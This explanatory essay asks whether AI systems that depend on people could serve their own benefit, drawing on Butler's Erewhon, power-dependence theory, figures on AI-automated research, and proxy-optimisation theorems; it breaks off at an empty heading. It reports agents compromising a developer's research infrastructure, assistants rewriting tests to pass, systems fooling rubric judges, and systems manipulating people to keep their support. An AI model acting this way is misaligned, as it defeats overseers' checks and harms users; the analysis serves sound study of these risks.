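# Whether AI systems that depend on people could come to serve their own benefit in ways people do not foresee

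## The question, from Samuel Butler to present AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems exist because people design, train, repair and pay for them, supply them with data, chips and electricity, and permit them to run. People give this support because the systems are useful. The question is whether depending on this support ensures that the systems keep benefiting people. A system that stopped doing so could be expected to lose its customers and then its data centre. But a system could depend on people entirely and still act on a distorted version of what is good for them. It could also influence people to keep supporting it whether or not they benefit.

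### Butler's argument

The worry is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He replaced Darwin's natural selection with selection by people, who keep and copy the machines that are useful to them and drop the rest. A footnote adds that human selection works faster than natural selection but makes mistakes, a point that matters more to the argument than Butler suggested.

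Butler writes in the letter that the interests of people and machines are inseparable, since each would fare terribly without the other, and that machines will therefore treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs. But he also writes that people grow more subservient to machines every day and should destroy them all immediately. He takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that the servitude has already begun.

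Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that gave up its machines long ago. Three chapters are presented as a translation of the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do so. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer says he fears how fast machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists.

In chapter 24 he takes up the obvious objection that machines act for our advantage and never their own. His critics argue that any machine that fails to give the service people expect will die out, and that machines must always remain servants because they exist only to serve human wants.

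He grants nearly all of this but denies that it settles anything, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". People already depend on machines as much as machines depend on them, and he gives the human race six weeks if it lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make one. People also compete with one another. Anyone who declines to replace a worse machine with a better one falls behind those who do, so people have little real freedom to withhold support. Meanwhile the work of tending machines grows, from stokers and colliers to the crews of the coal ships, and he wonders whether more people now look after machines than look after people. In his account, no machine disobeys or deceives anyone, and each purchase is sensible and benefits the buyer.

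Other critics had told Butler that machines cannot be a form of life because people make them and they do not reproduce. He answers with red clover, which sets no seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it, and people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. The comparison is good in that the clover spreads even though neither it nor the bee has plans for the other. It is weaker in another respect, since people can redesign machines or choose different ones, while a bee can do neither with clover. How much this protects people depends on how well they choose, which brings us back to the 1863 footnote.

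Butler returns to the hope of kind treatment in chapter 25, but now attributes it to complacent contemporaries. They argue that machines will need people to feed them, nurse them and bring up their young, and so will rule strictly but keep their subjects well. The change will be too gradual to offend anyone, and most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The treatise's author never refutes this argument. He says he has nothing in common with people who argue this way, and demands the destruction of three centuries of inventions.

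Butler's own comparison weakens this hope, because farmers depend on sheep and still eat them. Butler saw the difficulty and replied in the letter that machines cannot eat us, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of mistreatment. Needing a species is a reason to keep it going, but a much weaker reason to keep its members well. Researchers can use models of mutual dependence to test when keeping a species going also keeps its members well. The letter also limits the hope, because it says machines will need people only until they can reproduce by themselves.

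It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. He denied mocking Darwin, and told him that the real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that reasons from likenesses in nature. The parody is a reason for caution when borrowing from it, since a likeness to clover or to horses can suggest a mechanism but the mechanism needs separate evidence.

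### Limb or parasite

The treatise gets one serious reply in the novel, from a writer who holds that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and man a "machinate mammal". He says a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A limb has no interests apart from the body it belongs to, so on this view there is no separate question of what benefits the machine. He loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy the inventions of the previous 271 years. Butler seems to have argued both sides. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalls a second newspaper article that treated machines from a different point of view and became the basis of a few pages of the book.

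The train is a somewhat difficult case for the reply that machines are extra human limbs. If the train is a foot, a passenger who pays the fare can use it but does not steer it, and the railway company has its own purposes.

The extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, is a respectable modern form of the limb view. They argue that if a notebook does for its owner what memory does for other people, the notebook is part of the owner's mind. They require it to be reliably at hand and the owner to trust it more or less automatically. *Taking iPhone Seriously* calls these the "trust and glue" criteria and objects that they conflict with people's everyday responsibility for what they believe. Clark applies the view to present AI systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as basic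 human nature. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses the work of José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who write of "AI-extenders", systems so closely coupled to a person's thinking that taking them away would remove the ability they supply. Hernández-Orallo and Vold have people with Alzheimer's disease in mind, among others.

By contrast, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks ask in a 2025 paper whether smartphones are parts of our minds or parasites. *The six-legged smart phone*, their short account of the paper, defines a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with a host while harming the host. In a mutualism, both sides benefit. Brown and Brooks argue that phones began as mutualists, but that some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users, and the relationship became parasitic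 "at least some of the time". Brown also told the *ANU Reporter* how much phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes. Stephen Downes (2025) finds a middle position in the paper, in which phones are "symbiotic partners" that can do good and harm.

The harm people suffer when they lose a technology cannot decide between the two views. Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds* repeats Clark's remark to *Wired* that interfering with his phone would be like giving him some brain damage. No doubt it would, but someone who has moved their banking, memories and sense of direction onto a phone will suffer without it even if they would have been better off never starting. The same is true of Butler's six weeks, on the scale of a species. The fair comparison is with the life that person would have led with other tools, which is much harder to observe.

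A device can be part of someone's mind and still not serve them. David Spurrett argues in *The Extended Cuckoo* that extended minds are compatible with parasites. A spider's web does part of the spider's perceiving by filtering and passing on vibrations. Some jumping spiders pluck other spiders' webs to lure the owners out, and vary the signal with the size of the prey. The more of its thinking a creature does outside its head, the more of it others can tamper with. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Ryan Timms and Spurrett therefore sort external supports by whose interests they serve. A hostile support relies on the same human capacities as a benign one, but exploits the user for someone else's gain. The Erewhonian critic is therefore answering a question about where the mind stops, while Brown and Brooks are answering one about who profits.

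Researchers can study the second by finding situations in which the user's interest and another party's interest diverge, and seeing which one the device's behaviour serves. A limb would always serve the user's interest, while an app that keeps offering videos at two in the morning to someone who has set a bedtime is serving another party's. To call the whole relationship parasitic, one would also have to add up the benefits and harms across all of the device's uses, and for phones the answer probably differs from one app to the next.

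Sources disagree about who holds the evidence. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) says users are often uniquely placed to testify to the difference between extension, useful scaffolding and harmful dependency. Brown, in the Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), describes the exploitation as often covert. Both are partly right, because users know what they sat down to do, while the company has logs of what a feature does to millions of them. *Doom Researching* (2026) distinguishes AI that augments a person's work from AI that substitutes for their judgement. A person who has handed over their judgement to AI has also given up the means of noticing that the arrangement is bad for them.

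Brown and Brooks take the idea of policing from reef fish. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by nipping the fish themselves, and the larger fish respond by chasing the cheats away or no longer visiting them. Policing of this kind requires the ability to detect exploitation and to withdraw, and phone users have little ability to do either.

In all this, though, only the company gains, not the phone. A parasitic phone is a tool that one group of people uses on another, which is bad enough but differs from a machine that serves its own benefit. Spurrett's account is more general. He writes that the producer of a manipulation could be anything that stands to gain from it, and he predicts that a manipulation will probably occur if its producer gains more from it than it loses by producing it and some selection process can find it. Whether an AI system can stand to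 gain anything depends on how developers make it.

### How developers make an AI system and replace it

A chatbot or coding assistant is built on a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

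In later stages the developer has the network attempt tasks and gives each attempt a number called the reward. The number may come from human raters, from a second network that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, for instance whether a program passes its tests. In the simplest method the weights θ then change by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the task, y the attempt, R the reward, α a small step size, and p the probability that the network gave to that attempt. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the same attempt more likely. A positive reward moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. Methods in practical use add refinements, such as comparing each reward with an average, but the principle is the same.

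Under the formula, the reward strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring attempt, including habits the developer never thought of. R only multiplies a change to the weights, so nothing in the procedure requires the system to want the reward. Training works on the rating or test result, which is a measurable proxy for what people actually want.

The developer then deploys the system by copying the finished weights onto many servers, where the copies answer users or carry out tasks, usually without further change to the weights. A system may keep notes between sessions, but most lasting changes come from the next round of training. The developer tracks ratings, complaints, return visits and revenue, then trains a successor, often with much of the same training method and data. Sometimes it starts from the old weights or from text the old system wrote. Eventually it withdraws the older version.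 Systems linked in this way form a lineage.

Developers choose among candidate versions of an AI system, customers among products, and investors among companies. Selection means only that the variants people copy or keep more often become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Butler's steam engines also went through selection, but slowly.

### Three meanings of benefit

Doing well on an assigned objective could now count as good for a machine. For example, a company might train an assistant to get high ratings from customers. If the assistant flatters a customer and gets five stars, it has done well on that objective, and one might call this its benefit in the way that a fast time benefits a racehorse's record.

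Training may also have given the network a goal, meaning a disposition to choose whatever leads to some outcome, even in situations unlike those in training. If that outcome is closed complaints, any event that closes complaints serves the system's goal, even if customers are furious and the ratings fall.

Or the company may like this version, run ten thousand copies of it, and build the successor from it. The version then benefits as clover benefits from bees, by becoming more common and lasting longer.

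An AI system can perform well, achieve its goal or stay in use without doing the others. A model with the best scores may cost too much to run and be withdrawn within months, while a cheap, mediocre one becomes widely used. If an assistant pursues its goal of closing complaints by deleting them, it will succeed for a while, and then people will stop using it.

Only the learned goal involves anything like wanting, and only in the limited sense that the system selects actions by what they lead to. It need not feel anything. Butler's treatise does not distinguish these meanings. It describes a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato that sends its shoots along a cellar wall towards the window, and suggests that such behaviour is conscious. One can accept these observations without accepting that conclusion. The plant behaves in its own interest because plants that did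 so left more descendants, which does not require any desire.

So even if AI systems want nothing, which would rule out a learned goal, they could still come to serve their own benefit through spread. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a system's popularity as evidence that it would resist being switched off.

### Failing to foresee and failing to notice

"In ways people do not foresee" could also mean that designers fail to predict, before release, what a system will do, that users fail to see what it is doing to them while they use it, or both.

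On Brown and Brooks's account, the attention-capturing phone app is a failure of the second kind only, because its designers meant it to hold attention and did not advertise the fact. A coding assistant that rewrites a program's tests to make the program pass can be the reverse. Its behavior surprises the developer but is obvious within minutes to any user who reads the code. The hard case combines both kinds of failure. For example, an assistant's ratings might rise a little whenever it agrees with people, and its users might grow surer of their opinions over several years. No one would have planned this, and each answer would look fine on its own.

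The remedies differ as well. Testing before release helps catch effects that designers miss. For effects that users miss, they need disclosure or someone outside the company who can examine the effect across many people. If a developer knows about a harmful effect and carries on, the harm is due to that decision rather than a failure of foresight.

### The argument in premises

Without Butler's analogies, and with present AI systems in the place of steam engines, the argument runs as follows.

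1. AI systems stay in existence and spread only while people support them, and people support the systems that are useful or seem so.
2. The objectives that developers train on, and the measures by which people decide what to keep, are proxies for human benefit. Some outcomes do well on the proxy and badly by people.
3. Some systems will act in ways that secure their own support, either because they have learned goals that staying in operation helps to achieve, or because selection keeps the variants that attract support. One of the two is enough.
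4. People's power to withhold support does not reliably direct it to the systems that benefit them and away from the others. Butler's objector assumed that it does; if he was right, the argument fails here, whatever the truth of the rest.
5. Changing what people want, believe or do is one way to secure support, and training or selection can find it.
6. The changes arrive in small steps that seem acceptable at the time, and reversing them becomes expensive before people see where they lead. Without this premise people might lose by the arrangement for a while and then put it right.

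AI systems that depend on people could come to serve their own benefit at people's expense, in ways people do not foresee. "Benefit" here means either achieving a goal the system has learned or becoming more widespread.

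## What AI systems need from people

People provide AI systems with seven main kinds of support: research and engineering, data and judgements, chips, buildings and electricity, money, repair, and permission. Losing some of these would stop a system within seconds, while losing others would make no visible difference for months.

A power cut would stop the running copies of a finished model, but its weights are stored in a file that stays on disk, so the model could run again when the power came back. If people stopped doing AI research instead, the existing copies would keep running, but no successor would be developed.

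### Seven kinds of support

Electricity is the most urgent need. Power companies supply it to data centres that construction firms build. Without it, the servers stop almost at once unless batteries and diesel generators take over, and the generators run only as long as someone delivers fuel. Software already does much of the minute-to-minute balancing of a grid, and a solar farm can run for long stretches with nobody on site. But people build the power lines and repair them after storms, and a machine that replaced them would have to climb, dig and weld in places not prepared for it.

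People can withdraw permission nearly as fast. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on and brought it back with heavier restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on one group of models, Astra, because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power that went to Astra fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

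Governments can withhold permission too, though so far they have required rather little. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent American state laws require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that governments should now do more. Publishing a safety plan is a much weaker requirement than getting a regulator's approval to run a model. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

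Managers can also have software approve agents' actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. People designed this arrangement and can end it, but most approvals of individual actions now come from software.

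Repair is less urgent, though something is always broken in a large data centre. A service that answers users loses a little capacity with each dead chip and could keep running for some time. A training run across thousands of chips is more fragile, because one failure can halt it until software or an engineer restarts it from the last saved state. Technicians repair hardware, such as burnt-out power supplies, and engineers fix software. AI systems are much closer to replacing the engineers than the technicians. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

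Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this kind of support mathematically. The copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect them all at once. In the model, h_H is people's capacity to restore the copies afterwards, and h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, or autonomous restoration. The higher the ratio h_A/h_H, the less the lineage needs people after a failure, and the more weakly selection favours helping them. h_A is a parameter that the paper does not measure. Judging by Anthropic's example, it is above zero for some software faults, at least when an engineer points the system at the problem, but it must be close to zero for hardware.

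AI developers get money from customers and from investors, who cover spending that comes before income. A company with reserves could last for months after these payments stopped. Lo and Zhao observe that an AI lineage's own revenue can finance further copies, so a successful lineage might do without investors, but it would still need customers. A developer that replaces engineers with AI agents also needs more money and chips, which other people supply. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

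Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs many of them and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuits. If deliveries stopped, the chips in data centres would go on working for years, but their owners could not add more. Chip factories are already highly automated, and robots carry the silicon wafers from machine to machine. People still install and adjust the machines, work out why a batch has failed, and produce the chemicals and spare parts in other factories, often in other countries. To replace these people, an AI system would have to do all of this work in all of these places.

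AI systems also need new research, most of which the developers' own staff do, and new data. A system already in use can go without these longer than anything else it needs from people. Its weights are fixed, so it would answer as before even if every researcher resigned. But its line of models would not last long against competitors. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, and customers would probably leave a model that went several cycles without a successor.

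The training data come from people whose writing ended up on the internet, mostly written with no thought of AI, and from the raters, specialists and users who judge a system's answers. Automatic scoring and text from older models can replace some of this data, and work best where a machine can check the answer. It is harder to tell whether advice helped someone without asking them or observing how things went for them.

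A lineage needs all seven jobs done, so it would still need people if it could do only six. For example, a lineage that did all its own research but could not replace an electrical transformer would eventually stop running without people's help. A lineage will therefore need people until even the hardest of these jobs is automated. How much power this need gives people is a separate question.

### Emerson's account of power

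Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives the account of this that sociologists still use. He objected to calling a person simply "powerful", since someone can dominate one neighbour and defer to the next. Power belongs to a relation, and it comes from the other side's dependence. On his definition, A depends on B more when A has more invested in goals that B controls, and less when A can reach those goals elsewhere, allowing for what the alternative costs. He left the exact formula to experiment. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. The theory then says

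P_ab = D_ba and P_ba = D_ab

where P_ab is A's power over B and D_ba is B's dependence on A. If A's power is the greater, A has a power advantage of P_ab − P_ba.

Emerson explains this with an example of children at play. Two children who have only each other to play with depend on each other equally, and take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them, A, but not B. Now only A has another playmate. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games, without any of the children necessarily understanding why.

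Emerson thought that a relation in which B depends on A more than A depends on B is unstable, and that four changes could bring it back towards balance. B can want less of what A offers, as when a child loses interest in playing with another. B can get it from someone else, as when the child finds other playmates. B can make A value the relation more, usually by giving A status, which is easy to give and which many people prize. Or the weaker parties can form a coalition, so that A has nobody else to turn to. Emerson distinguishes these changes from "cost reduction", in which B learns to be less bothered by A's demands, which makes the relation more comfortable but leaves A's advantage as it was.

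Emerson's actors are persons or groups, so applying his theory to an AI system is an analogy. His "goals" include rewards that an actor obtains unconsciously, so a model that spreads without wanting to could still depend on whoever copies it. The analogy is weaker for power, because power is visible only when one party makes a demand that the other resists, and a model in ordinary use makes no demands of its developer. Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as dependent on people, but they study the growth of populations rather than power.

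Emerson illustrated his theory with invented scores from 1 to 5, and with that caution, the same can be done for a developer and a model that writes code for it. The model runs only on the developer's servers and has no alternative to them, so its dependence on the developer is 5. The developer has good engineers and could buy a rival model, so its dependence on the model is 1. The developer's power advantage is 5 − 1 = 4.

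All four changes could happen between a model and its developer. The model would depend less on the developer if it had less to lose. If staying in operation served none of its goals, threatening to shut it down would have no effect, though the developer would also have no reason to make threats. The model would also be less dependent if it could run elsewhere. If the developer published the weights, or a thief copied them, other companies could keep the model going, and its score might drop to 3. The developer might also come to value the model more as its engineers rely on it in their daily work. In a coalition, the rival models the developer might switch to would act together with this one. The developer can also lose its alternatives without a coalition, by letting go the engineers who could have done the work.

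Suppose the last two changes raise the developer's dependence on the model from 1 to 4. The developer's advantage then falls from 4 to 1, although the model needs the developer as much as before. People can therefore lose power over a machine whose need for them stays constant, because their own need for it has grown.

The example also treats the developer as the only supplier. AI systems need people, but those people are spread across many companies and governments, most of which are replaceable. In Emerson's example of a monopoly, many house builders depend on a single lender, who has the advantage over each of them. AI systems are closer to a builder with many lenders to choose from. Even if they depend entirely on humanity, any particular person has little power over them unless people act as a coalition. Anthropic makes much the same point about pausing AI development. It says a single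 laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly change who was ahead. To give society more time, it says, several leading laboratories in several countries would need to stop together, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

### How much of the research AI systems now do

The human share of the work is shrinking fastest in research and engineering, where developers have also published the most figures. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main body of software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly claimed 90% or more, but that figure also counted scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier version of the 90% claim and concluded that it was true for a minority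 of teams, and that the company-wide average was closer to 50% of merged lines.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. An Anthropic risk report from February relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well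 before automating all of it.

Research also requires choosing what to do next, and Anthropic tested whether Claude could do this. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude the work up to that point. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model from April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model from November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that Claude can offer a useful second opinion to a researcher who has gone wrong, but is far from able to replace one who is doing well.

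In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates each piece of AI research work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share was under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

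Claude did much of the measuring behind this striking rise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high. A steady bias would affect the level more than the trend, but the bias may change when a new model replaces an old one as the rater.

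OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day of an agent's work may also achieve much more or much less than a day of a person's.

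OpenAI's agents still need a good deal of help from people. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents produced, and the company says that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

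All these figures come from two companies that sell the systems they are measuring and gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, although both also warn that faster automation could weaken human control. Both describe agents carrying out more and more of the work while people still do most of the choosing and checking. It is disputed whether agents will take over those tasks too. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found experts divided on how likely automation was to cause a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic thinks AI systems may eventually acquire research judgement, as they have other skills they once lacked, but it concedes that present training methods might never produce it.

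### Factories, power lines and robots

Even a fully automated laboratory would run on chips and electricity that people supply. Anthropic accepts that the pace of chip manufacture or of grid expansion could turn out to be the real limit on AI progress, although it thinks a stall unlikely. It also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If a share f of the original time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

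1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose design and paperwork take up 30% of the time needed to build a chip factory, and AI cuts that time to zero. Building the factory then goes only about 1.4 times as fast (1 / 0.7), because pouring concrete and installing machines still take as long as before. Anthropic has seen the same effect in its own work, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

Robots would have to do the remaining 70%. Anthropic expects that they "might quickly follow" AI systems that can improve themselves, but adds that such systems would not immediately change industrial production. OpenAI has a target date for its automated researcher, but neither company's account gives a date for AI systems that could maintain their own hardware.

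In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson estimate how fast this stage could go. They argue that once AI has automated all intellectual work, robot factories using present-day physical technology could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. This growth rate doesn't tell us when that automation will happen. It also depends on how much the robots can make for themselves. A factory that produces robot arms and motors but buys its chips from human suppliers can grow only as fast as those suppliers deliver. The slowest part of the supply chain limits growth, and for AI systems that may well be the chip factory, which is among the most intricate things people build. But a chain that people run at its present speed because of habit, cost or regulation could go faster with enough money and cheap expertise.

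Hadshar and Davidson also describe an earlier stage, in which AI systems direct human workers who still do the physical labour. AI systems would then need people as much as they do now, and perhaps more of them, to lay cables and replace failed parts. Those workers could still refuse, but doing so would be harder than it is for an engineer today, because they would need to know what the work was for and refuse together.

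## How an instruction to benefit people departs from their benefit

Almost a century after Butler's letter, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, complained that people still dismissed its warning too easily. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. People assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and concluded that its makers can always step in and correct it. Wiener replied that draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and that a machine may finish its work long before anyone understands how.

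Wiener's best-known warning is about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses one had better be sure of having given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he can't sense the position of his body.

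The factory owner chose a purpose that a machine could measure, but a developer who wants an AI system to benefit people first has to find a measurable substitute for benefit.

### From "benefit people" to a number

Suppose a developer wants an assistant whose answers benefit the people who use it. It may take years to learn whether medical or career advice helped, so the developer hires raters, shows them two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The raters follow written guidelines, spend a few minutes on each pair and don't see what happens to the person who follows the advice. The developer therefore ends up targeting what raters prefer on reading instead of what benefits users.

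Raters cannot judge every answer that training produces, so the developer relies on a network that predicts their choices, known as the reward model. It gives each answer i a score r_i, and the usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)/β))

where β measures how noisy the choices are. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2β means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The choices don't include the raters' reasons. If longer answers tended to win because they were more thorough, the reward model may learn to favour length.

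The developer then trains the assistant to get high scores, using the score as the reward R in the formula for changing the weights. In a simpler method, best-of-n, the assistant writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. Both methods favour unusual answers, which the reward model has had the least training on.

Developers now often use automated judges in place of some of the raters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with a fixed set of general principles. In a more recent version, a language model marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. This makes the standard more explicit, but an assistant can learn to meet the criteria without giving a better answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which systems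 learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell, and other work in which they exploited the judge's biases. Some have fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some systems score better in mathematics without getting more answers right, either by padding their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps or by leaving out nearly all the steps.

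Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Each step in the training process is a reasonable answer to a practical difficulty, and for most requests people find the resulting assistant more useful than the untrained network. The problem comes from how hard the developer then optimizes for the reward.

### What happens to the goods the proxy omits

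Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when that pressure does harm. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that depends on only some of the features, and the robot maximizes it.

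According to the first theorem, if this process settles, it does so with every omitted feature at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of an omitted feature, use the freed resources for a feature that counts toward its score, and score higher. This happens even if the robot has no hostility to the omitted features.

Suppose a person values three goods in amounts a, b and c, and true value is √a + √b + √c. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. The proxy, √a + √b, leaves out the third good. There are 9 units to divide among the goods. The person starts with (2, 2, 5), and the system moves units from the third good to the other two.

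| Division of the 9 units | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5) | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The proxy rises throughout, from 2.83 to 4.24. True value also rises at first, because the person began with more of the third good than was best. It peaks at (3, 3, 3) and ends at 4.24, well below where it started. Most of the fall comes at the end, when losing the last unit of the third good removes a full point of value and the proxy gains 0.24. Someone who checked the system only during the first half would have found the proxy working well.

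Full optimisation doesn't always leave people worse off than they were. Someone who started with (0, 0, 9) would have a true value of 3 and would gain from the move to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their first theorem alone doesn't show the outcome is bad. Their second theorem shows, roughly, that if every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value below any given level. In the three-goods example, the loss is limited because no good can fall below zero.

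Both theorems assume that the robot optimises completely, which no real system does, and that the features left out of its objective are not linked to those included. In practice they often are. A company that wants customers to come back for ten years has some reason to keep them healthy, even if it does not measure their health. The theorems are therefore a warning about where strong optimisation pushes, but they do not predict how far any product will go.

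Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation service for which four things matter: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the service optimises only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair.

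They also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the omitted features exactly as they were. Every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a true gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the omitted features. The second is to keep changing the proxy. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. In the three-goods example, this is 1/(2√x) for a good of which the person has x. At (2, 2, 5) the sensitivities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.22, so the proxy should start with the first two goods. At (3, 3, 3) all three sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the system or change the proxy.

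This second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder them from changing its objective. If the robot might waste something, people can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Wiener's warning had the same condition about speed, and a monthly stock count would have been enough to protect his factory owner.

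A proxy can also go wrong by including something that people value only as a means. For example, a company might add a small reward for return visits because people who benefit from an assistant tend to come back to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward but is followed by a very long wait, while staying at the intermediate step earns a small reward continually. The policy with the highest average reward is to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

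### How soon the true score falls

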